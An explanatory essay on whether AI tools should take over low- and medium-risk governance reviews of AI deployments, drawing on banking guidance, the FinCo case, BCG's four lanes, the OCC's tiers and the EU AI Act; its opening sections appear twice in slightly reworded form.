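# Using AI tools to govern AI: automating low- and medium-risk reviews

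## What is proposed, and the review work it would take over

Model governance is the procedures an organisation uses to record, assess, approve and monitor its AI systems and models. Banks have long done this for the statistical models behind lending and trading. Companies in many other industries now do it too, because language models have brought AI into ordinary office work and customer service. A review usually covers one deployment, meaning one AI system put to one use in one setting. A language model that summarises meetings for a sales team and also answers customers' questions about their bills counts as two deployments, because a wrong answer to a customer does more harm than a poorly written meeting summary.

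Somebody has to review each deployment, and few people are qualified to do it. The proposal is to let AI tools handle the reviews of low- and medium-risk deployments and keep the experts for the high-risk ones. Such a tool, an AI reviewer, runs on a language model and classifies a submitted deployment, checks it, or recommends a decision on it. Whether this is a good idea depends largely on which parts of the review the tool takes over, so it helps to see a full review first.

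### One chatbot, from inventory to monitoring

Suppose a bank wants to put a chatbot in its mobile app to answer questions about fees and cards. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) gives a good public outline of what should happen next. The Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, issued it as a non-binding consultation draft. The draft divides the life of an AI system into seven stages, from inception to retirement, but notes that no standard set of stages exists.

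The product team that wants the chatbot first enters it in the inventory, the bank's register of its AI uses. The team records what the chatbot is for, which model it runs on and why they chose it, which uses are prohibited, what data it draws on, which customers it affects, which suppliers it depends on and who is accountable for it. Some large banks keep all this in dedicated software that also tracks approvals. The Financial Stability Board notes that banks with less AI manage with spreadsheets.

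Next, the deployment gets a risk tier (low, medium or high), which determines how much review it receives. The product team usually makes the first assessment, and risk staff may challenge it. They consider what the chatbot can do on its own, which systems and customer data it can reach, and whether a person could realistically oversee it. They rate its risk first without safeguards (inherent risk) and then with them (residual risk). A chatbot that can only quote fees might be rated medium, while one that can move money would be rated higher. Materiality, which in US bank guidance means a model's importance given its exposure and purpose, also affects the amount of review.

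Then the team has to produce evidence. It writes down the chatbot's assumptions and known limits. Testers then verify that the chatbot meets its specification and validate that it does its job under realistic conditions. One New Zealand, a telecommunications company, provides an example of a testable requirement. *Designing Decision Rights for AI* (Sebastian, Weill and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's AI agents resolve more than 60 per cent of the questions customers ask in its app, and that its leaders set one absolute rule, never to get a price wrong for a customer. Testers can put every tariff question they can think of to the chatbot and compare its answers with the price list, whereas a rule such as "be helpful and fair" would be much harder to test.

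Approval tends to take more than one step. The consultancy Guidehouse recommends a nine-step sequence in which reviewers assign a final risk rating before anyone builds the system and hold a second review before it goes live. Approval may also need more than one kind of reviewer. McKinsey's *How financial institutions can improve their governance of gen AI* points out that a chatbot that gives customers financial advice combines models with ordinary software and carries technological, legal and data-related risks. A committee of model-risk specialists may not be able to judge such a system alone.

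Once the chatbot is approved, the bank releases and monitors it. One New Zealand, for example, first releases its agents to small groups of customers, and each agent has a named business owner who is responsible for its results. Bank staff log what the chatbot does, check for declining performance and reassess its risk tier periodically, or sooner if something goes wrong or the chatbot takes on new work.

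Banks commonly divide these jobs among three "lines of defence". The product team and its business unit form the first line and are responsible for the risk. Risk and compliance staff, the second line, assess the deployment independently and keep an overview of AI risk across the bank. Internal audit, the third line, checks whether the other two did their work. The Financial Stability Board calls it essential that the people who test and audit a system are separate from those who develop it.

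Many organisations have an AI risk committee but no dedicated governance staff. In a survey of Fortune 500 executives by the claims administrator Sedgwick, reported in *Fortune* (Estrada, 2025), 70 per cent said that their companies had an AI risk committee, 41 per cent that they had a dedicated AI governance team, and 14 per cent that they were fully ready to deploy AI. Internal audit appears even weaker among the companies that develop the models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 developers, and seven got zero for internal audit of AI risk. Those frameworks cover the developers' most capable models, not everyday business deployments, so the result only suggests that internal audit of AI risk may be rare elsewhere.

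### How the queue formed at FinCo

van der Meulen, Jewer and Levallet (2026), in *Minimum Viable Governance for Generative AI*, a briefing from the MIT Center for Information Systems Research, describe what happens when a company builds all of this and demand then outruns it. They interviewed seventeen leaders in 2025 at a global financial services firm that they call FinCo. After generative AI arrived in late 2022, FinCo's employees began drafting client messages and summarising reports with tools that nobody had sanctioned. Alarmed executives responded with principles, a company-wide policy, a secure internal chatbot platform named FinGPT, and AI Review Committees. The policy alone took close to a year and drew in hundreds of stakeholders.

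At FinCo, regional committees reviewed low- and medium-risk proposals monthly, and a corporate committee reviewed high-risk ones quarterly. Even so, a low-risk AI agent prototype with no sensitive data waited six months for approval. Employees needed approval from the legal team and a review committee just to use FinGPT, a platform FinCo had built for safe experimentation.

At one meeting a month, the committee would have met about six times during the six-month delay, so the calendar alone cannot explain it. Van der Meulen and colleagues blame fixed meeting dates combined with too many proposals, which produced queues in which a low-risk request moved no faster than a high-stakes one. Risk, compliance, legal, procurement and architecture teams also each had their own assessment criteria outside the committee, and committee members worried about risk consistently outnumbered those who spoke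 for the business. A tool that read submissions in seconds would have helped with the backlog but done little about the five sets of criteria.

Frustrated teams went back to unsanctioned tools, and this "shadow" use became more widespread than before the committees existed. FinCo's board then ordered an urgent redesign. The briefing does not cover the results of that redesign. The remedies it describes come from other organisations, and none uses an AI reviewer. The evidence comes from interviews about one pseudonymous firm, and the six-month prototype is a single example. Still, the case gives a concrete example of the harm slow review can do, including to safety, because a deployment that never enters the queue gets no review.

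### BCG's four lanes

The consultancy BCG proposes a fuller remedy in its 2026 advice on AI risk. A team that wants to use AI fills in a short online questionnaire in which each question corresponds to a possible risk. Software then routes the request according to how bad a failure would be, whether the company has seen a similar use before, and whether safeguards for it already exist.

| Lane | What belongs in it | Review and speed | Share of requests | Example |
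|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Service | Common uses with low inherent risk | No wait for approval; entry in the inventory; hours | At least 75% | Assistant that summarises internal meetings and drafts follow-up emails |
| Trust but Verify | Elevated but familiar risks with proven safeguards | Quick review of what has changed; days | Up to 20% | Existing customer-service chatbot extended to a new product line |
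| Strategic Review | High or novel risks | Thorough review by experts from several functions; no time given | 5–15% | Assistant that drafts credit memos for small-business loans |
| Prohibited | Unacceptable risks | None, since policy rules the use out | No figure | Agent that changes account settings or starts transactions without human approval |

The shares are BCG's estimates, and it gives no data for them. It says that the Self-Service lane "could conceivably" cover three quarters of requests or more. In a companion piece, a BCG consultant advises companies to approve low-risk uses automatically and imagines a business user who submits 20 uses and gets 18 approved at once. He suggests that this user will accept a closer look at the other two. This is plausible, but the numbers are illustrative and don't come from a client's records. He also writes that companies frequently call him in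 to clear this kind of bottleneck. BCG therefore has a commercial interest in the solution, which is a reason to treat its percentages with caution.

BCG's scheme doesn't require a language model. A web form and a few fixed rules could do the routing, and the Self-Service lane is automatic in the sense that no person has to give approval.

### Drafting, recommending, deciding

"Automating review" can mean three arrangements, which differ in how much a person still does.

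In the mildest version, the tool might read the chatbot's design documents, fill in the inventory entry and draft the risk assessment, and a member of staff would then correct its work. This kind of drafting is already routine outside governance. One insurer in the Financial Stability Board's case studies uses AI to draft preliminary underwriting assessments in about 45 seconds. Its staff used to take one to three days, and underwriters still review each draft.

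A tool that recommends goes further by comparing the case with the rules and proposing an outcome, or at least flagging problems. *Data Product MCP* (2026) describes a system for managing access to company data in which a GPT model reads a request, its stated purpose and the relevant contracts and policies, then warns of possible violations. The owner of the data sees the warnings and records the approval or rejection. The Financial Stability Board reports a similar arrangement at one large bank, where an AI agent proposes new fraud detection rules and fraud analysts review every one before it takes effect. Drafting and recommending are both forms of first pass, the work an AI reviewer does before a person decides.

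When the tool decides, it either closes the case without human review (automatic approval) or sends it to a human expert (escalation). Meta has moved in this direction with its product risk reviews. At FinCo, the idea might have conflicted with the firm's responsible AI principles, one of which was "no automated decision-making".

Advocates move between monitoring and automated decisions without clearly separating them. Emre Kazim, co-chief executive of Holistic AI, a vendor of AI governance tools, makes the boldest version of the case in SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall* (2026). He writes that AI should govern AI while people set the standards and own the consequences. He starts with monitoring, where software watches running systems for anomalies and alerts people to serious ones, then moves on to enforcement and to thresholds for when an AI may act independently. Someone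 could accept the monitoring and reject the rest, because automatic approval removes the human decision that an alert leaves in place.

The software company Luminos.AI and the law firm ZwillGen make a more limited claim for their joint product, which automates risk assessments for common issues such as bias. Luminos.AI's chief executive, Andrew Burt, told the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance staff, that customers should use software for whatever is replicable and lawyers for the rest. ZwillGen's Brenda Leong added that the automated assessments do not replace a lawyer who verifies them and signs them off. But Burt foresees companies that need legal review of thousands of models. If a lawyer verifies every assessment properly, a backlog will form again, and if the lawyer merely signs, the tool has in effect made the decision, even if the procedure assigns it to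 the lawyer.

Existing tools also cover the steps of a review unevenly. *PASTA* (2026), which presents a system for checking AI against several policies at once, sorts them into risk predictors, tools that test a system's behaviour, tools that interpret policy, and commercial platforms. The risk predictors focus on the harms of a particular use and tend to leave out data governance and documentation, among other things, so a bank that bought one would still have to check most of its chatbot's file.

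### The case for handing work over

Everyone who argues for automating reviews cites volume. BCG describes companies that have gone from a handful of models to hundreds of systems and tools, with product teams and front-line staff all adding more. The number of systems is the relevant figure for automated approval. Kazim writes in SiliconANGLE that a single fraud model may evaluate millions of transactions an hour, which is a good reason to automate monitoring. But a bank with one fraud model has only one deployment to approve, and nobody proposes sending each of the model's outputs to a review committee.

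The gap between FinCo's six months and BCG's "hours" gives some idea of the speedup advocates hope for, although FinCo's figure is an actual time and BCG's is a design target. Delay loses business and, as FinCo found, leads to AI being used without review. The legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier make a related argument about the cost of complying with AI regulation.

Some disagreement among human reviewers is useful, which complicates the argument that AI would make reviews more consistent. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a systematic literature review, finds that human reviewers interpret correctness and acceptable risk differently. A single AI reviewer with one set of instructions should vary less, although language models can give different answers to the same question. According to the review, technical teams may look at a system's statistical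 performance over a whole population, while business staff may care whether an individual result crosses an operational threshold. A good review of the bank's chatbot would report both its average accuracy of 99 per cent and the wrong fee it quoted to one customer. An AI reviewer that consistently looked only at average accuracy would miss the wrong fee.

That leaves expert attention, to my mind the strongest of the arguments.

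## What is proposed, and the review work it would take over

Model governance is the set of procedures an organisation follows to record, assess, approve and monitor the AI systems and models it uses. Banks have long done this for the statistical models behind lending and trading. Companies in many other industries now do it too, because language models have brought AI into office work and customer service. A review usually covers one deployment, meaning one AI system put to one use in one setting. A language model that summarises meetings for a sales team and also answers customers' questions about their bills counts as two deployments, because a wrong answer to a customer does more harm than a clumsy meeting note.

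Every deployment needs a review, and few people are qualified to do one. The proposal is to have AI tools handle the reviews of low- and medium-risk deployments and keep the experts for the high-risk ones. Such a tool, called an AI reviewer, runs on a language model and classifies a submitted deployment, checks it, or recommends a decision on it. Whether this is a good idea depends largely on which parts of the review the tool takes over, so it helps to look at a full review first.

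### One chatbot, from inventory to monitoring

Suppose a bank wants to put a chatbot in its mobile app to answer questions about fees and cards. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) gives a good public outline of what should happen next. The Board coordinates the work of national financial authorities, and the document is a non-binding consultation draft. It divides the life of an AI system into seven stages, from inception to retirement, but says that no standard set of stages exists.

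The product team that wants the chatbot first adds it to the inventory, the bank's register of its AI uses. The team records the chatbot's purpose, the model it runs on and why they chose it, any prohibited uses, the data it draws on, the customers it affects, the suppliers it depends on and who is accountable for it. Some large banks keep these records in dedicated software that also tracks approvals. The Financial Stability Board notes that banks with less AI use spreadsheets.

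The product team then makes a first assessment of the deployment's risk tier (low, medium or high), which sets how much review it gets. Risk staff can challenge that assessment. They consider what the chatbot can do on its own, which systems and customer data it can reach, and whether a person could realistically oversee it. They rate it once as if no safeguards existed (inherent risk) and again with the safeguards in place (residual risk). A chatbot that can only quote fees might be rated medium, while one that can move money would be rated higher. The amount of review also depends on materiality, which in US bank guidance means a model's importance given its exposure and purpose.

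Then the team has to produce evidence. It writes down the chatbot's assumptions and known limits, and testers check that the chatbot meets its specification (verification) and does its job under realistic conditions (validation). One New Zealand, a telecommunications company, provides an example of a testable requirement. Sebastian, Weill and colleagues (2026) report in *Designing Decision Rights for AI* that the company's AI agents resolve more than 60 per cent of the questions customers ask in its app, and that its leaders set one absolute rule, which is never to get a price wrong for a customer. Testers can check a chatbot against that rule by asking it every tariff question they can think of and comparing its answers with the price list, whereas "be helpful and fair" would give them much less to test against.

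Approval tends to take more than one step. The consultancy Guidehouse recommends a nine-step sequence in which reviewers assign a final risk rating before anyone builds the system and hold a second review before it goes live. Approval may also require more than one kind of reviewer. According to McKinsey's *How financial institutions can improve their governance of gen AI*, a chatbot that gives customers financial advice combines models with ordinary software and carries technological, legal and data-related risks. A committee of model-risk specialists may therefore not be able to judge it alone.

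Once the chatbot is approved, the bank releases it and monitors it. One New Zealand, for example, starts its agents with small groups of customers, and each agent has a named business owner who is responsible for its results. The bank's staff log what the chatbot does, check for declining performance and reassess its risk tier periodically, or sooner if something goes wrong or the chatbot takes on new work.

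Banks commonly divide these jobs among three "lines of defence". The product team and its business unit form the first line and are responsible for the risk. Risk and compliance staff, the second line, assess the deployment independently and keep an overview of AI risk across the bank. Internal audit, the third line, checks whether the other two did their work. The Financial Stability Board considers it essential that those who test and audit a system stay separate from those who develop it.

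Many organisations have AI risk committees but lack dedicated governance staff. In a survey of Fortune 500 executives by the claims administrator Sedgwick, 70 per cent said their companies had an AI risk committee, 41 per cent said they had a dedicated AI governance team, and 14 per cent said they were fully ready to deploy AI (Estrada, 2025, in *Fortune*). Internal audit looks even more limited among the companies that develop the models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 developers and gave seven of them zero for internal audit of AI risk. Those frameworks cover the developers' most capable models, not everyday business deployments, so the result only hints at how rare internal audit of AI risk may be elsewhere.

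### How the queue formed at FinCo

van der Meulen, Jewer and Levallet (2026), in *Minimum Viable Governance for Generative AI*, a briefing from the MIT Center for Information Systems Research, describe what happens when a company builds all of this and demand then outruns it. They interviewed seventeen leaders in 2025 at a global financial services firm that they call FinCo. After generative AI arrived in late 2022, FinCo's employees began drafting client messages and summarising reports with tools that nobody had sanctioned. Alarmed executives responded with principles, a company-wide policy, a secure internal chatbot platform named FinGPT, and AI Review Committees. The policy alone took close to a year and drew in hundreds of stakeholders.

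FinCo's regional committees reviewed low- and medium-risk proposals monthly, and a corporate committee reviewed high-risk ones quarterly. Even so, a low-risk AI agent prototype that contained no sensitive data waited six months for approval. Employees needed sign-off from the legal team and a review committee just to use FinGPT, a platform FinCo had built for safe experimentation.

A six-month delay spans about six monthly meetings, so the meeting schedule alone cannot explain it. Van der Meulen and colleagues blame fixed meeting dates combined with too many proposals, which created queues where low-risk requests moved no faster than high-stakes ones. Risk, compliance, legal, procurement and architecture teams also each had their own assessment criteria outside the committee, and members worried about risk consistently outnumbered those who spoke for the business within it. A tool that read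 submissions in seconds would have helped with the number of proposals but done little about the five sets of criteria.

Frustrated teams went back to unsanctioned tools, and this "shadow" use spread more widely than before. FinCo's board then ordered an urgent redesign. Van der Meulen and colleagues report no results from the redesign, and the remedies they describe come from other organisations and don't involve an AI reviewer. FinCo is a pseudonym for a single firm, and the six-month prototype is one example. Still, the case shows concretely how slow review can do harm, including to safety, because a deployment that never enters the queue gets no review.

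### BCG's four lanes

The consultancy BCG proposes a fuller remedy in its 2026 advice on AI risk. A team that wants to use AI answers a short online questionnaire in which each question corresponds to a possible risk. Software then routes the request according to how bad a failure would be, whether the company has seen a similar use before, and whether safeguards for it already exist.

| Lane | What belongs in it | Review and speed | Share of requests | Example |
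|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Service | Common uses with low inherent risk | No wait for approval; entry in the inventory; hours | At least 75% | Assistant that summarises internal meetings and drafts follow-up emails |
| Trust but Verify | Elevated but familiar risks with proven safeguards | Quick review of what has changed; days | Up to 20% | Existing customer-service chatbot extended to a new product line |
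| Strategic Review | High or novel risks | Thorough review by experts from several functions; no time given | 5–15% | Assistant that drafts credit memos for small-business loans |
| Prohibited | Unacceptable risks | None, since policy rules the use out | No figure | Agent that changes account settings or starts transactions without human approval |

The shares are BCG's estimates, and it gives no data for them. It says the Self-Service lane "could conceivably" cover three quarters of requests or more. In a companion piece, a BCG consultant advises companies to approve low-risk uses automatically. He imagines a business user who submits 20 uses and gets 18 approved at once, and suggests that this user will accept a closer look at the other two. That reaction is plausible, but the numbers are hypothetical and don't come from a client. The consultant also writes that companies frequently call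 him in to clear such bottlenecks. BCG sells help with the problem it describes, which is a reason to treat its percentages with caution.

BCG's scheme does not require a language model. A web form and a few fixed rules could do the routing, and the Self-Service lane is automatic only in that it needs no human approval.

### Drafting, recommending, deciding

"Automating review" can mean three arrangements, which differ in how much a person still does.

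In the mildest version, the tool might read the chatbot's design documents, fill in the inventory entry and draft the risk assessment for a staff member to correct. Companies already divide other work this way. An insurer in the Financial Stability Board's case studies uses AI to draft preliminary underwriting assessments in about 45 seconds, which used to take its staff one to three days. Underwriters still review the drafts.

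A tool that recommends goes further by comparing the case with the rules and proposing an outcome, or at least flagging problems. *Data Product MCP* (2026) describes a system for managing access to company data. A GPT model reads a request, its stated purpose and the relevant contracts and policies, and flags possible violations. The data's owner sees these warnings and records the approval or rejection. Similarly, the Financial Stability Board reports that an AI agent at one large bank proposes new fraud detection rules, and the bank's fraud analysts review every one before it takes effect. Drafting and recommending are both forms of first pass, the work an AI reviewer does before a person decides.

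The tool decides, without a person, whether to approve a case automatically or escalate it to a human expert. Meta has moved in this direction with its product risk reviews. At FinCo, the idea might have conflicted with the firm's own principles for responsible AI, one of which was "no automated decision-making".

Advocates move between different proposals for using AI to govern AI. Emre Kazim, co-chief executive of Holistic AI, a vendor of AI governance tools, makes the boldest version of the case in SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall* (2026). He writes that AI should govern AI while people set the standards and own the consequences. He starts with monitoring, in which software checks running systems for anomalies and alerts people to serious ones, then moves to enforcement, and then to thresholds for when an AI may act independently. Someone could accept the monitoring and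 reject the rest, because an alert leaves the decision with a person, unlike an automatic approval.

A partnership between the software company Luminos.AI and the law firm ZwillGen claims less for its product, which automates risk assessments for common issues such as bias. Luminos.AI's chief executive, Andrew Burt, told the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance staff, that customers should use software for whatever is replicable and lawyers for the rest. ZwillGen's Brenda Leong added that the automated assessments do not replace a lawyer who verifies them and signs off on them. But Burt foresees companies that need legal review of thousands of models. If lawyers verify every assessment properly, companies will again have to wait for them, and if they sign without checking, the tool is in effect making the decisions, even if the procedure assigns them to a lawyer.

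Existing tools also cover the steps of a review unevenly. *PASTA* (2026), which presents a system for checking AI against several policies at once, sorts them into tools that predict risks, test a system's behaviour or interpret policy, and commercial platforms. The risk prediction tools focus on the harms of a particular use and typically leave out data governance and documentation, among other things. A bank that bought one would still have to check most of its chatbot's file.

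### The case for handing work over

Everyone who proposes automating reviews cites volume. BCG describes companies that have gone from a handful of models to hundreds of systems and tools, with product teams and front-line staff all adding more. Kazim writes in SiliconANGLE that a single fraud model may evaluate millions of transactions an hour. But nobody proposes sending each of those outputs to a review committee, and a bank with one fraud model has one deployment to approve. The millions of transactions are a good reason to automate monitoring, but the case for automating approval rests on the hundreds of systems.

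Comparing FinCo's six months with BCG's "hours" gives some idea of the speedup advocates hope for, although FinCo's figure is an actual duration and BCG's is a design target. Delay loses business and, as FinCo found, leads to AI use that escapes review. The legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier make a related argument about the cost of complying with AI regulation.

*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a systematic literature review, finds that human reviewers may interpret correctness and acceptable risk differently. A single AI reviewer with one set of instructions ought to be more consistent, though language models do not always give the same answer twice. However, some of the disagreement among people is useful. Technical teams may look at a system's statistical performance over a whole population, while business staff may care whether an individual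 result crosses an operational threshold. A good review of the bank's chatbot would include both an average accuracy of 99 per cent and a wrong fee quoted to one customer. A tool that checked only the average would be consistent but would always miss the wrong fee.

Probably the strongest argument for automating these reviews is that it frees experts to focus on riskier systems. A committee that spends its morning on meeting summarisers has less time for the assistant that drafts credit memos, and constant manual checking tires people. The same literature review concludes that the field should move towards "selective human oversight", in which people look at the cases that most need them. But if the company cuts its review staff in proportion to the hours saved, the risky deployments will get no more attention than before.

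### Sorting is already a risk judgement

Sending a case down the fast lane means deciding that nobody needs to study it. The person or system that sorts the cases therefore makes the most important decision about most deployments, early and with the least information. BCG says that the answers to its questionnaire "accurately assess the inherent risk" of a use, but offers no evidence for this. The answers come from the sponsoring team, which wants a quick approval and may not know where the risk lies. An agent with a minor administrative task can look harmless on a form, but the Financial Stability Board warns that such an agent can still have access to a significant amount of sensitive data.

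Competent people also sort similar systems differently. BCG's example of a use that most organisations should prohibit is an agent that can change customers' account settings or start transactions without human approval. One New Zealand lets AI agents act for customers, for example to upgrade a plan, and Sebastian and colleagues present this as a well-defined decision that can be automated with clear guardrails. BCG's agent differs in that it also uses a newly adopted model and outside data, but a short questionnaire would have to capture those differences and give them the right weight to sort the two systems correctly.

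BCG's chatbot example raises the same difficulty. A company extends an approved customer-service chatbot to a new product line. The request goes to Trust but Verify because the model and the data handling are familiar. That route is fine if the new line is phone accessories, but if it is consumer loans, customers will start asking whether they should borrow, which changes the risk even though the technology is the same. A medium rating would then be under-tiering, meaning a lower tier than the risk warrants.

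Human sorters make these mistakes too, since FinCo's risk ratings were also judgements, but automatic approval makes a mistake less likely to be caught later. A committee member who reads a mis-sorted proposal may notice the word "loans", whereas nobody reads a case after the tool closes it. One highly regulated organisation that van der Meulen and colleagues studied periodically checks whether the risk of its initiatives has changed. Such a check would eventually catch the chatbot, but perhaps only after it had given lending advice for some months. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* lists which cases should go to a person among the open questions.

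### What tiering achieves without AI

The regulated organisation with the periodic second look also shows how much a company can do without an AI reviewer. High-risk initiatives there go to a full committee. Medium-risk ones can proceed on self-service platforms with built-in controls, and teams with low-risk ones go ahead on their own with approved tools. Staff route cases using simple intake forms, which they can read when they have time instead of waiting for a meeting. FinCo also sorted its cases, but sorting saves work only when lower-risk cases get lighter review, and FinCo still sent its low-risk ones to a committee.

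A company that introduces tiers and an AI reviewer in the same month will be tempted to credit the AI with all the time saved, though the tiers may account for most of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm gets 100 requests a month and spends ten expert hours on each, or 1,000 hours in all. It then sorts requests into tiers in BCG's proportions, using a web form and fixed rules. Seventy-five requests now need no expert, twenty need a two-hour check and five still need the full ten hours. The total falls to 90 hours, a saving of 910 without a language model. An AI reviewer that then took over all the medium-risk checks would save 40 more.

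If the form sorts badly and an expert has to spend an hour reading each submission to assign its risk tier, tiering leaves 190 hours of work. A tool that did both the sorting and the medium-risk checks would save 140 of those hours. So the AI reviewer saves the most time where fixed rules fail and sorting a case takes judgement, which is also where its mistakes are hardest to foresee.

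## How a deployment is given a risk tier

A company that sorts its deployments into risk tiers has to choose its criteria, and published schemes use different ones. US bank regulators look mostly at how much a model matters to the bank, while EU law starts from what a system is for. Developers of the most capable AI models rate the model itself, regardless of how it is later used. The same tool can therefore be low-risk under one scheme and high-risk under another.

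Suppose the bank with the chatbot buys a tool that ranks job applicants' CVs and uses it for a handful of specialist vacancies a year. The tool scores each CV against the job description, and a recruiter reads down the ranked list and picks people to interview.

### Materiality at US banks

On 17 April 2026, the US Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced the guidance on model risk that banks had followed since 2011. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), breaks a model's risk into parts.

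Inherent risk comes from the model's complexity, the number and importance of its assumptions, and the quality of its input data. (Risk staff also use the phrase to mean a deployment's risk before any safeguards.) Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's business decisions. A bank can often measure it, for example by the size of the loan portfolio the model affects. Purpose is a matter of judgement. The agencies generally consider a model riskier if the bank uses it to meet a regulatory requirement or to manage its financial risks.

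Exposure and purpose together determine materiality, and the agencies want more rigorous oversight for models that rank high on either. A model that forecasts losses on a small portfolio has little exposure, but it can still be material if the bank relies on the forecast to satisfy a regulator. The agencies ask banks to judge materiality together with inherent risk, which can be high for a complicated model that only supports a minor marketing decision and low for a simple model behind a huge mortgage book. They add that an accurate, well-built model can still carry high risk if people use it for something it was not designed to do.

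Banks may deem some models immaterial, but they should still identify those models, monitor their performance and watch for conditions that would make them material later. A scoring model that a bank tries out on 200 loans might be immaterial in March but central to its lending by December. If the bank had dropped the model from its records in March, nobody would be in a position to notice the change.

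The agencies also ask banks to assess risk in aggregate. Suppose five lending models all use the same forecast of house prices. Each might deserve a medium rating alone, but one bad forecast would cause errors in all five at once. A human or AI reviewer who reads one submission at a time cannot see this shared risk without the inventory and a record of what each model depends on.

The guidance is not binding, and the agencies say that examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. The agencies can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

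The CV-ranking tool could be given one of the lowest risk tiers. The agencies define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and a few hires a year have little effect on a large bank's finances. Recruitment isn't a way of managing financial risk either. The costs of a discrimination lawsuit could reasonably count as model risk, but the definition doesn't refer to harm to the applicant who loses a job.

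### Generative AI and the OCC's four tiers

The April guidance does not cover the CV tool if it runs on a language model. The agencies left out generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which takes actions on its own. They called both "novel and rapidly evolving" and left banks to choose suitable controls under their own risk management. This exclusion also applies to the bank's fee chatbot and many of the new deployments that fill review queues, so the guidance is an incomplete basis for an automated tiering system.

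The agencies planned to ask the public about these systems. The OCC promised a joint request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future" in *Model Risk Management* (2026), its bulletin announcing the guidance. Nearly two months later, on 12 June, a Reuters report carried by CNA, *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, still described the request as a plan, though examiners were already asking banks about AI in routine examinations. The FDIC has issued its own request, which mentions agentic AI, but it concerns the agency's examinations of banks' information technology, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

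The OCC then filled part of the gap alone by publishing a framework on 4 November 2026 to help its examiners assess generative and agentic AI. Following a recent executive order, the OCC (2026) calls AI "super intelligence" throughout, but the term includes ordinary AI tools. The framework proposes to classify a use by the consequences of failure, how much power the bank has given the AI to act, and the degree of human oversight, more than by technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

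The framework has four illustrative tiers, which the law firm Crowell & Moring sets out with examples in *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026).

| OCC tier | Profile | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Acts directly, with partial or full autonomy; hard or impossible to reverse; high impact on customers or finances | Autonomous payment agent; real-time credit decisions; release of fraud holds |
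| High | Acts directly or weighs heavily in a decision; a person monitors and can intervene; moderate to high impact | AI-assisted underwriting; customer messages initiated by an agent; code assistance for changes to internal code or data access |
| Moderate | Supports a decision that a person must approve; reversible; limited data sensitivity | Summaries of internal documents for credit memos; assisted research |
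| Low | No customer or financial data; no direct action; full human control | Internal productivity tools; general code assistance; questions from employees |

Even with examples this specific, familiar cases are hard to classify. Nobody approves the fee chatbot's answers before customers read them, so it doesn't match the moderate profile and isn't under full human control, which points to a high rating. But a bank could defend a medium rating, because a wrongly quoted fee is usually easy to correct and the customer, not the chatbot, starts the conversation.

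Code assistance appears in two tiers, depending on what it can change, so a form that recorded only the type of tool would not distinguish between them. BCG and the OCC also seem to differ on credit memos. BCG sends an assistant that drafts credit memos for small-business loans to its Strategic Review lane, which handles high or novel risks, whereas the OCC lists summarising internal documents for credit memos as moderate risk. The tasks differ, since a draft may contain a recommendation and a summary may not, but both inform the same lending decision. An AI reviewer trained on BCG's examples would learn a different boundary between tiers from one trained on the OCC's.

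According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*, the OCC's framework has no mandatory formula and no fixed controls for each tier. Crowell & Moring note that the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence* (2026) describes its language as largely permissive, with many references to what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. The OCC also discloses that it prepared the framework with the help of AI and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it. Advocates propose a similar first pass by AI for companies, although deciding cases is a different task from drafting a framework.

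The OCC gives no recruitment example, but its profiles suggest that the CV tool is moderate risk if the recruiter really approves each outcome and high risk if the ranking weighs heavily in the decision. Crowell & Moring warn banks that rely on human review in a risk assessment not to let the reviewer's role shrink to "a nominal click". If that happens, the tool's tier is wrong even though the software hasn't changed.

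### The EU's list of uses

The EU's AI Act gives a firmer answer by listing uses in advance. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes four classes. The Act bans some practices outright, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. It imposes its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. A third class, which includes chatbots, mainly carries transparency duties, so customers must know they are dealing with an AI. Most AI falls into the remaining class, minimal risk.

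An AI system can be classed as high-risk under Article 6 in two ways. The first is for AI that is a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, under the EU legislation listed in Annex I, which covers medical devices, toys and lifts. The second is through Annex III, a list of sensitive areas that includes recruitment and the management of workers, creditworthiness, pricing of life and health insurance, education and law enforcement. The CV-ranking tool falls under recruitment. The bank's size and the number of vacancies don't matter, because the Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of the people affected, and an applicant can be harmed just as much when vacancies are rare.

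Article 6(3) of the Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts an Annex III system from the high-risk tier if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. To qualify, the system must do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already completed, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing the human assessment, or do preparatory work for an assessment. A program that converts CVs into a common layout could qualify. The supplier is the first to judge whether its system qualifies and must document that judgement, but it has an interest in the lighter duties that come with the exemption.

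However, the exemption does not apply to an Annex III system that profiles people, which is always high-risk. Profiling, in EU data protection law, means processing personal data automatically to evaluate a person, for example to predict how well they will perform at work. A tool that ranks applicants by suitability would ordinarily do this. It would then be high-risk even if a recruiter made the final choice, whereas under the OCC's profiles the recruiter's role might lower the tier.

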